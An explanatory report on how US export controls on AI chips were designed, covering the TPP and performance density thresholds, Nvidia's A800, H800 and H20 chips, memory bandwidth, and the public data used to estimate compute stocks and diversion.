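# Public data on chip performance and national compute stocks in the design of US semiconductor export controls

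## What do the US chip controls restrict, and what must their authors know?

US semiconductor export controls are licensing rules that limit the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the memory and machinery used to make them, to China and some other countries. The current controls date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS said it was acting because China was using advanced computing to plan military operations, design weapons, including nuclear weapons, and surveil its own citizens.

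Officials who write such a rule must set a numerical limit on chip speed. To judge whether the rule works, they also need to know roughly how much computing power China holds, how many chips reach it illegally and how much computing a leading AI model requires. Outside researchers estimate all four quantities from public records, and much of the public argument over the controls relies on their figures.

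### AI chips and their units

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. AI models need such chips because a model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and using it means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. In training, chips run huge quantities of text or images through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters to reduce it. Inference means running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

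A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Researchers measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, rates its H100 chip at roughly 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If an H100 averages 40% of its rating, a training run of 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) would take one H100 about 8,000 years. About 32,000 of them would finish in three months, which is why companies link chips by the thousand. Each chip does only part of the work, so it must continually exchange results with the others, and the rate at which it can do so is its interconnect bandwidth.

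Inference may need only a handful of chips to produce a single answer, though a service with millions of users needs a great many. The chip must read the model's parameters from memory to produce each word, so memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own memory) often matters more than arithmetic speed. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), BIS called HBM critical to both training and inference at scale.

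The legal measure of chip speed is total processing performance, or TPP. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, TPP is calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it is processing, and taking the highest product across all the bit lengths it supports. The speeds exclude any gain from sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and can double the advertised figure. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the product is the same. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that specialise in short numbers on the same scale as chips that specialise in long ones. The calculation covers everything on a circuit board, so a designer can't lower the TPP by splitting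 one fast chip into several slower ones on the same board. A companion measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres and is a rough gauge of how advanced the chip is.

For counting whole fleets of chips, researchers prefer the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total rated 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses it to add up chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368 (296 × 8) and makes each chip worth 0.15 H100e. The unit is convenient but crude, because it leaves out memory and interconnect. By rated speed, nearly seven H20s equal one H100, but fewer are needed to match it at inference because the H20 has fast memory.

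### How a licence requirement works

BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations. A controlled chip can be exported lawfully if BIS grants a licence. An exporter first looks the product up on the Commerce Control List, which lists advanced AI chips under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether the sale needs a licence then depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If it does, the exporter applies, and BIS and other agencies review the application under a stated policy. For China, the 2022 rule set a presumption of denial for most applications, which means they are refused unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. Other policies are case-by-case review and a presumption of approval.

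Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's chips, so a rule that covered only goods shipped from the United States would miss them. BIS also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with US equipment or software, under the foreign direct product rule.

Under BIS's second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* rule (2023), licensing depends on both the destination and the buyer. The rule extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate. According to CSET, BIS would probably refuse a licence to sell an H100 to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese firm Alibaba, but would probably grant one for a sale to a Saudi subsidiary of the French firm OVHcloud. It would review a sale to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany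 case by case.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and told it five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely.

The regulations have not always been enforced as written. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which set country quotas. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes how it also imposed a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and a new control on the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced AI models. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial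 Intelligence Diffusion* also lists new licence exceptions to ease approved exports. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that officials would not enforce the Framework. Formal repeal took another eighteen months. In the meantime, exporters could reasonably ask whether the 2023 requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms had lapsed too, because the Framework had absorbed it. BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not.

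Two further changes came in 2026, one loosening the controls and the other tightening them. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which is similar to the H100 but has more and faster memory. The exporter must certify, among other things, that US customers will face no delay and that total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the shipments to US customers.

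The November rule extended the controls to remote access, the use of chips over a network by a customer in another country. Before the rule, a Chinese firm could lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that the export regulations do not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS (2026) said the new rule aims to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment. The rule does this by requiring a seller to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule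 Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS revises the chip criteria and extends the requirement to more countries and to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS adds controls on HBM and 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and puts 140 more entities on its restricted list |
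| 13 January 2025 | BIS releases the AI Diffusion Framework |
| 9 April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that H20 exports to China need a licence, as Fidelity reported |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips to China |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that sales to Chinese-headquartered firms need a licence wherever the firms are |
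| 19 November 2026 | A licence requirement for overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms takes effect, and most of the AI Diffusion Framework leaves the books, as Morrison Foerster explain |

### Four quantities and the records that bear on them

Chip speed is the easiest of the four to establish, since manufacturers publish it. CSET classified more than 100 chips under the 2023 rule from public documents such as datasheets, but it could not find the die area of some, so it could not calculate their performance density. Unannounced chips are harder still to assess. CSET notes that contract manufacturers such as TSMC, which makes chips to other firms' designs, have no tool for determining TPP or performance density from a customer's design file and mostly rely on what the customer tells them. BIS has more information when someone applies for a licence. Under the January 2026 rule, the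 applicant must supply the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample before export.

A compute stock is the total AI computing power that a country or company holds at a given date. The January 2026 rule depends on this quantity more explicitly than the earlier rules, because BIS wrote that its conditions should keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. There is no public register of chips to check this against, so outsiders start by dividing the revenue in company accounts by estimated prices to get a number of chips. The accounts don't reliably show where those chips are, because a customer's billing address may be in a different country from the one the chips are shipped to. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue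 from customers with a billing address in Singapore had risen 80% to $10.1 billion, while the figure for China had fallen to $2.8 billion. These changes do not establish that chips reached China through Singapore. Nvidia stated in its filing that goods billed in Singapore are "almost always shipped elsewhere", and that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue it booked there.

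Customs data track the physical flow of chips more closely because they record what crosses a border. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines customs data with domestic production figures to estimate where AI chips end up. However, customs categories are broad, so a server with eight AI chips can share a code with a server that has none.

Comparing two countries' customs records can also hint at diversion, the redirection of lawfully sold chips to a buyer or country for which no licence was given. Epoch AI found that China had recorded far more server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia had recorded as exports to China. The volume of such trade matters to the rules. In November 2026, BIS cited diversion risk when it added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Other evidence comes from individual cases. In an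 indictment, US prosecutors may name the chips, quantities, prices and shell companies, but only for schemes that investigators discovered. Reporters have found sellers and buyers whom prosecutors never charged, often through sources that nobody else can check. An analyst who uses either kind of case to estimate a national total has to guess what share of the trade has been discovered.

The fourth quantity is the amount of computing a leading model needs, without which a limit on compute means little. The November 2026 rule sets the threshold for "significant" compute at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. At the 40% rate assumed earlier, a cluster of that size would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but it could train a much smaller model in weeks or serve a finished one to many users. The evidence on training compute comes mostly from papers in which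 developers describe their models. A reader can use a standard formula to estimate the FLOP from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, then check the result against a second estimate based on the number of chips and the hours they ran. Many leading developers no longer publish these details, and papers often omit the experiments and failed runs that came before the final run.

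A small group of organisations does most of this compiling:

- Epoch AI covers the widest range, with datasets on chip sales, chip imports and models that draw on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage, press reports and customs records.
- CSET works mainly from the regulations and from chip specifications.
- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a smaller research group, have studied smuggling through court cases, press investigations and trade patterns.
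- ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, follows Chinese-language material that English-speaking analysts often miss.
- SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, models chip production from industry contacts and supply-chain data, and sells much of the detail to subscribers, so others can rarely retrace its figures.

These bodies read and reuse one another's work. Two estimates that agree may therefore share an input.

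Much of the best evidence is not public. Chipmakers know their orders and customers, and governments have intelligence. Licence applicants under the January 2026 rule must tell BIS how many units they have shipped in the United States and give it a list of remote users in China and seven other places. After the 2022 rule, one commenter asked that any licensing data BIS had to release include applications still pending, returned without action or approved with restrictive conditions. BIS replied that the request was somewhat outside the scope of the rule.

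Another commenter on the 2022 rule argued that there is much about commercial supply chains and technologies that the US government "does not fully understand", and urged BIS to seek technical advice before publishing. BIS said national security justified its speed, adding that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components. It also said that it had received 43 public comments on the 2022 rule, and that it had worked "extensively" with its Technical Advisory Committees, through which industry advises the agency, to revise the limits that define a controlled chip.

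## How were the chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023 set?

For their first year, the limits required a licence to export a chip to China only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with chips that calculated just as quickly but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023, BIS worked with its advisory committees to revise the limits so that they covered those chips too.

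### The October 2022 test

Under the 2022 rule, BIS required an exporter to classify a chip in three steps:

1. Multiply speed by bit length, much as for TPP, using the manufacturer's highest advertised figures.
2. Add up the rates at which the chip sends and receives data over all its connections, leaving out those to volatile memory (working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off).
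3. Treat the chip as controlled if the product is at least 4,800 and the total data rate is at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits (600 × 8), or with 300 trillion at 16 bits (300 × 16).

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was the usual chip for training large models before the H100. Nvidia's datasheet lists 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 624 × 8 is 4,992, which is 192 (4%) over the limit of 4,800. The 16-bit speed of 312 trillion gives the same product, as does the 4-bit speed of 1,248 trillion that Nvidia lists in its technical description of the chip. The product is much lower only at 64 bits (19.5 × 64, or 1,248), a length that scientific simulations use and AI models rarely need. NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips, carries 600 GB/s, which is exactly the interconnect threshold. The ordinary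 PCIe connection to the rest of the computer adds another 64 GB/s.

An A100 running about 4% slower would have been outside the rule. This close fit suggests that officials started from the A100's published figures, but BIS did not explain in the rule how it derived either number. Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export administration at BIS, told exporters in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the measures would "only apply to the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today". To draw such a line, officials had to know how fast the most advanced chips were, which was publicly available in datasheets.

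An exporter's question submitted for the briefing said that, several weeks before the rule, BIS had sent letters to Nvidia and its American rival AMD requiring licences to export certain chips to China. According to the companies' public statements, the chips were Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI250 and MI250X. Kendler declined to comment on whether BIS had issued any such letters. Based on advertised speeds, the A100 has the lowest score of the four (the MI250 comes to about 5,800), so an official who wanted to cover all four and little else would set the limit at roughly 4,800. It is plausible that the A100's specifications fixed the threshold, but neither the rule nor the briefing records that they did.

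### The A800 and H800

The test covered only chips that met both thresholds, so a designer could avoid it by staying below either one. Nvidia kept the chips' performance scores and lowered their transfer rates. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, which has the A100's score of 4,992 but an NVLink rate of 400 GB/s instead of 600. The H800 followed in 2023. It kept the H100's speed at the short bit lengths that AI uses, and therefore its score of 15,832, but its NVLink rate was 400 GB/s instead of 900. Both chips stay under 600 GB/s even when the PCIe connection is added. The cap had to be one that buyers could not reverse, because the rule also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the higher rate.

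The cut in link speed might slow training only slightly. Suppose a cluster of A100s spends 10 hours of every 100 waiting for chips to exchange results. The A800's link takes 50% longer to move the same data, so the wait grows to 15 hours and the run takes 5% longer. The H800's link takes 2.25 times as long as the H100's, so on the same assumption the run takes 12.5% longer. A buyer could make up for either slowdown by adding chips. The actual slowdown depends on the model and on the skill of the engineers, who can avoid much of the wait by having chips calculate while data is in transit. It is larger if a training run needs far more communication than assumed here.

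BIS reached a similar view in the 2023 rule. After a review that drew on open-source reporting, public comments and intelligence, it wrote that certain uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The rule's explanation of this finding does not name the A800 or the H800. CSET linked the finding to those chips, noting that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the interconnect limit that BIS removed.

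### The October 2023 revision

BIS dropped the interconnect test and defined two tiers by TPP and performance density. A data-centre chip falls in the upper tier, and needs a full licence, in either of these cases:

- its TPP is at least 4,800;
- its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

It falls in the lower tier in either of these:

- its TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and its density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92;
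- its TPP is at least 1,600, and its density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

For the lower tier, BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. A company that wants to ship such a chip to China must notify BIS and then wait up to 25 days while BIS and other agencies decide whether to object. It also needs a written purchase order, and it can't use the exception for military buyers. Shipments to covered countries that are not under a US arms embargo don't require notice. CSET describes the procedure for China as an expedited licence and notes that the standard of review is unknown.

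Put together, the limits form a staircase. The table shows how they apply to a data-centre chip bound for China.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | Density 1.6 to 3.2 | Density 3.2 to 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Free | Free | Notification | Full licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Free | Notification | Notification | Full licence |
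| 4,800 or more | Full licence | Full licence | Full licence | Full licence |

### Why density?

BIS said it added density to stop buyers from matching a restricted data-centre chip with a larger number of smaller ones. BIS already counted all the chips on a circuit board together, but that could not prevent this, because a buyer can put small chips on separate boards and link the boards.

The A100 shows how a density threshold helps. Its die covers 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. If Nvidia split the design into three equal chips and sold them on separate boards, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a rule based on speed alone would not cover them. But each chip's area would shrink in proportion to its speed, so its density would still be 6.04 and it would still need a full licence. If Nvidia split the design into four, each chip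 would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the rule at any density. BIS left that route open, though it becomes less attractive as the chips get smaller, because the buyer has to house, power and connect more of them.

BIS could have lowered the TPP threshold to 1,600 and not used density at all. CSET infers that officials wanted a limit of about that level but found that on its own it would also cover discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, performs about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,000. Its die measures 815 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.5 and it is not controlled. A newer chip with the same TPP on a die of 300 square millimetres would have a density of 6.7 and need a full licence. CSET explains that better designs and manufacturing fit more operations into less area, usually with less energy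 per operation and so at a lower training cost.

A chip's performance density depends on which silicon counts as area. BIS counts the area of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that CSET says manufacturers typically use at 16 nanometres and below. According to CSET, Kendler clarified in a November 2023 briefing that on-die caches count and separate memory stacks do not. If the stacks counted, a designer could lower a chip's performance density just by putting more memory beside it.

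A designer can still lower a chip's performance density by using a bigger die than its speed requires. How much this helps depends on the chip's TPP. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 falls outside both tiers if its area exceeds 750 square millimetres (2,400 ÷ 3.2). Factories can make a single die of that size, and Nvidia's H20 is close to this point. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres (4,800 ÷ 1.6), more than three times the area of an H100.

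Like the 2022 limits, the density threshold of 5.92 is just below the A100's 6.04, which is 2% higher. BIS did not explain how it arrived at 5.92. This second near match makes it more likely that officials used the A100 as their reference point, but the only evidence is still that the numbers are close.

### The data-centre criterion

Gaming chips do much the same arithmetic as AI chips, and recent ones have high performance density. To keep the new limits from covering more of them as they improve, BIS excluded chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is eligible for the notification procedure instead of needing a full licence.

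Under this criterion, chips with the same TPP and performance density can face different export rules. If two chips each have a TPP of 4,700 and a performance density of 7, the one sold for data centres needs a full licence for export to China, which BIS will probably refuse, while these limits do not restrict the one designed and sold only for gaming.

According to CSET, officials and compliance lawyers judge whether a chip is meant for data centres by looking at its physical features and the company's own publicity, including press releases and datasheets. A relevant physical feature is one that only a data centre would need, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket. Publicity is the weaker evidence, because a company can change how it describes a chip without changing the chip, and a buyer can install a gaming card in a data centre however it is marketed. BIS evidently thought the wording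 was too vague, since it asked the public how to define the excluded chips more specifically.

### Five chips under both tests

The table below applies both tests to five Nvidia chips, assuming a sale to China. The RTX 4090 is a gaming chip released in October 2022, and its interconnect figure is for its PCIe connection. The other four are data-centre chips in their board-mounted versions, and their interconnect figures are NVLink rates. Density is calculated using die areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800, 814 for the H100 and H800, and about 609 for the RTX 4090.

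| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Full licence |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Full licence |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Full licence |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Full licence |
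| RTX 4090 | 661 | 5,285 | 64 | 8.7 | Free | Notification |

All five chips have a TPP above 4,800, so they are controlled regardless of their density. The A800 and H800 lost their exemption simply because BIS removed the interconnect test. The density limits matter for slower chips, including any that Nvidia might design next.

The RTX 4090 has a higher TPP than the A100, but its slow interconnect kept it outside the 2022 rule. After BIS removed the interconnect condition, the chip's speed alone would have put it under a full licence requirement had the data-centre criterion not given it lighter treatment. The criterion thus partly replaced the interconnect limit as a way to separate chips that work well in large clusters from chips that only calculate quickly.

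### What the measure leaves out

BIS bases TPP on a chip's theoretical peak speed, which no chip sustains through a real training run. Nvidia states that its peak rates for the A100 assume the boost clock, the highest speed the chip reaches when power and temperature allow. Nvidia sells four versions of the A100 with the same rated speeds but power limits from 250 to 400 watts. A 250-watt version has less power to hold the boost clock but has the same TPP.

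The 2022 interconnect limit was just as blunt, because it did not distinguish between a link joining two chips and one joining all the chips in a server. Every version of the A100 offers 600 GB/s, but the plug-in cards reach it through a bridge that joins only two chips, which is much less useful for a large cluster.

Multiplying by bit length can also mislead. It counts two 8-bit operations as equal to one 16-bit operation, which is fair for the A100 because its scores at both lengths match. But a chip that specialises in 8-bit arithmetic can have a high TPP and still be a poor choice for training that needs 16 bits. The calculation also excludes memory bandwidth, and this omission became important once Nvidia had designed chips for the new limits.

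These defects matter in a measure of usefulness, but a theoretical figure is easier to apply consistently as a legal limit than a more realistic one. Speed in use varies with the model, the software and the engineers, so two laboratories could test the same chip in good faith and disagree about whether it needs a licence. An exporter, or an outsider who wants to check, can work out TPP in a minute from a published datasheet.

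BIS assumes that a chip's peak speed is the highest value the manufacturer claims in its literature. That works well as long as companies compete to advertise high speeds, but a company that designs a chip for China has a reason to claim less. The independent laboratory test that BIS added for H200-class chips in January 2026 reduces the risk of understated speeds for the sales it covers. A chip that is still in production may have no single right figure. According to CSET, manufacturers often cut a chip's performance during testing and packaging, so a bare die can have a higher TPP than the finished product.

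### What industry asked for

Many comments on the 2022 test were about arithmetic. One commenter pointed out that the rule relied on the word "operations" without defining it and that the industry had no consistent definition. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous.

In the 2022 rule, BIS defined the bit length of an operation as the highest bit length of any input or output, which made the A100's score ambiguous. The chip multiplies 8-bit numbers but adds up the products in 32-bit totals, so a literal reader could have scored it at 624 × 32, or 19,968, four times the 4,992 that results from using 8 bits. BIS's example of 600 trillion operations at 8 bits implied that 8 was the right multiplier, but the definition did not.

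Another note in the 2022 rule credited certain specialised circuits with 2N − 1 operations for N inputs. This is correct for multiplying N pairs of numbers and adding the results, which takes N multiplications and N − 1 additions. Under the same note, however, exporters also had to count each adjustable weight as an input. A circuit with 100 data inputs and 100 weights would then have 200 inputs and be credited with 399 operations, although it performs only 199.

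In 2023, BIS replaced all this with one formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, where each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The factor of 2 follows the datasheet convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is now that of the larger input to the multiplication, whatever the length of the output. For the A100 at 8 bits, this gives 2 × 312 × 8, or 4,992. The revision kept the A100's score the same as in BIS's example and ruled out interpretations that would have changed it.

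Makers of programmable chips had difficulty rating them because such a chip has no fixed calculating speed until the customer configures it. One commenter wanted a practical manual on how to do so. BIS considered a guide with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee but decided to simplify the text of the control instead. Another commenter worried that the reference to "bit-manipulation" could cover almost any data processing, including in the components of network routers. BIS replied that it had not intended to control telecommunications equipment.

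BIS refused a request to exempt computers that contain only a single controlled chip, saying that companies could then get round the chip limits by building the chips into larger products. When another question came up about how to calculate the aggregate data rate, BIS replied that it was retaining that parameter in the revised control and had rewritten the notes for clarity, but the revised control has no such parameter. A lesser control still has a data-rate test, set at 150 GB/s, but it restricts sales to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea, and not to China.

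BIS still considered limits on interconnect in the same rule. It asked companies to propose hardware that would let a limited group of AI chips, for example up to 256, exchange data freely with one another but would cap traffic between the group and outside devices at 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device might use a tamper-proof key to prove to the others that it belonged to the group. BIS said it could then exempt such products, because customers could train small and medium-sized models on them but could not combine them into a cluster for training the largest models.

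## Why did chips below the limits remain useful, and how did memory bandwidth enter the rules?

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay outside both control tiers of the October 2023 rules by cutting its arithmetic speed to about a seventh of the H100's. It also gave the chip faster memory than the H100, since memory speed is not part of either TPP or performance density. The H20 was slow at training large models but slightly faster than the H100 at some kinds of inference. US officials later added memory bandwidth to their criteria, first in a notice to Nvidia in April 2025 and then in the rule of January 2026.

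### The H20 under the 2023 test

Nvidia makes the H20 from the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with much of the arithmetic hardware switched off. Dividing the H20's TPP of 2,368 by that area gives a performance density of 2.9.

A data-centre chip with the H20's density enters the lower tier at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's TPP is 1.3% below that. A chip with the H20's TPP enters the lower tier at a density of 3.2, and the H20's density is 9% below that. If Nvidia had made the chip 1.4% faster, it would have had to notify BIS before shipping it to China.

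Because the rules no longer included an interconnect test, Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full NVLink rate of 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The H20 has 96 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, compared with 80 GB and 3,350 GB/s on the H100.

### Why memory sets the pace of text generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. To produce a token for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 GB of parameters and perform about two operations on each, a multiplication and an addition. That makes 140 billion operations. At the chips' peak rates:

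| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read 70 GB | 20.9 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Time for 140 billion 8-bit operations | 0.07 milliseconds | 0.47 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second | 48 | 57 |

The chip reads from memory and calculates at the same time, so the slower task determines the total time. Reading takes much longer than calculating on both chips, and the H20 is 19% faster even though its arithmetic is much slower.

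The H20's advantage can disappear when a company serves many users at once. The chip can read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for each user, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users but the parameter reading doesn't. In this example, the H20 falls behind the H100 at about 45 users. With 100 users, the H20 needs 47 milliseconds per round, while the H100 still needs 21.

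Long conversations make memory bandwidth the constraint again. The chip stores working data for each conversation, which it can't share between users and must read, along with the model, for every token. After loading the model, the H100 has 10 GB of memory left and the H20 has 26 GB. If each conversation takes up 2 GB, the H100 has room for five users and the H20 for thirteen, too few for arithmetic to become the constraint on either chip.

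In training, by contrast, thousands of tokens share each reading of the parameters, so arithmetic speed usually determines how long training takes. The H20 is far behind in arithmetic speed.

### Why inference came to matter more

Developers once did most of their computing for a new model in a single long training run on existing text, and a rule based on arithmetic speed suited that work. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 increased the share of computing used to generate answers, because they write out long chains of working first and so use many more tokens per answer.

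Developers also train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take much of the computing. Developers also use inference to write synthetic training text. A chip that generates text quickly can therefore help build a better model, even if it is poorly suited to the original training run.

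The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made this argument in *The H20 Problem* (2025). It cited analysts who expected inference to use 4.5 times as much compute as training by 2026. It also cited an estimate by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that inference had grown from 10% to 40% of Nvidia chip use in six or seven years. Neither figure separates inference for customers from inference for developing models, so they show that inference was growing but not how much the H20 would speed up Chinese research.

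### The case against the H20

The institute's immediate concern was a reported order by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for at least $16 billion of H20s, or 1.3 million chips at about $12,000 each. The institute said this would more than double the roughly one million already in China, and that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The 20% figure came from a November 2023 SemiAnalysis article and is close to the single-user calculation above.

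The size of the order depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The institute called it more than six times the size of Colossus, the 200,000-chip cluster of the American company xAI, by number of chips. By rated speed, the 1.3 million H20s equal about 200,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus. By memory bandwidth, they equal about 1.6 million H100s.

The institute also argued that the sales were probably illegal already. Since 2022, BIS has barred exporters from supplying even uncontrolled chips for a "supercomputer" in China. It defines a supercomputer partly as a system with at least 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion FLOP per second) of 32-bit performance within 41,600 cubic feet. Each H20 provides 74 trillion FLOP per second, so about 2,700 chips reach the performance threshold. The institute estimated that this many H20s in a standard layout would fill about 15,000 cubic feet, well within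 the volume limit. To stay below the threshold, the buyers would have had to spread their order over some 500 separate clusters.

The 74 trillion figure is the H20's speed in a shortened number format that Nvidia offers for AI work. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion, the limit would be about 4,500 chips. The order would still be enough for nearly 300 clusters, so the argument based on its size still holds.

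The evidence that Tencent had already broken the rule is weaker. The institute calculated that with fewer than 2,700 H20s, Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train its Hunyuan-Large model, and thought the company was unlikely to have waited that long. But Tencent's published instructions mention H20s only for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

To close the gap permanently, the institute proposed that BIS either add memory bandwidth as a control parameter alongside TPP and performance density, or restrict data-centre chips packaged with the kinds of HBM it already controlled. Since December 2024, BIS had required licences for HBM sold on its own but not for the same memory inside an H20.

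### April 2025 and the summer reversal

The government imposed the H20 licence requirement on 9 April, six days before the institute published its paper. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed with the US securities regulator on 15 April, the requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government thus made memory bandwidth a test for AI chips through a notice to one company, with the H20's specifications as the limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, AMD's MI308 reportedly came under restrictions too.

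The notice came six days before the paper, so the paper can't have prompted it. Earlier public work might have contributed. SemiAnalysis had pointed out the H20's inference speed in 2023, and the institute had recommended a memory-bandwidth control to the White House in March 2025. But the only official reason on record, as reported by Nvidia, is that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a Chinese supercomputer.

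In the filing, Nvidia did not address the institute's argument or say whether it accepted the government's reason. It warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2025) later reported a charge of $4.5 billion, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion of H20s. Huang's broader objection, repeated through 2025, was that the controls push Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers. The institute answered that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could not produce enough chips to replace the H20s, so American sales would add to China's compute.

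In July the Trump administration changed course and signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, Fortune reported. The licence requirement stayed, but officials were now willing to grant licences. By December, Chinese regulators had banned H20 imports, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), apparently to promote domestic chips.

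### The January 2026 rule

The H20 was slow enough to escape the limits. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's rated speed and more memory bandwidth. BIS implemented the decision in the January 2026 rule, which limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
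|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
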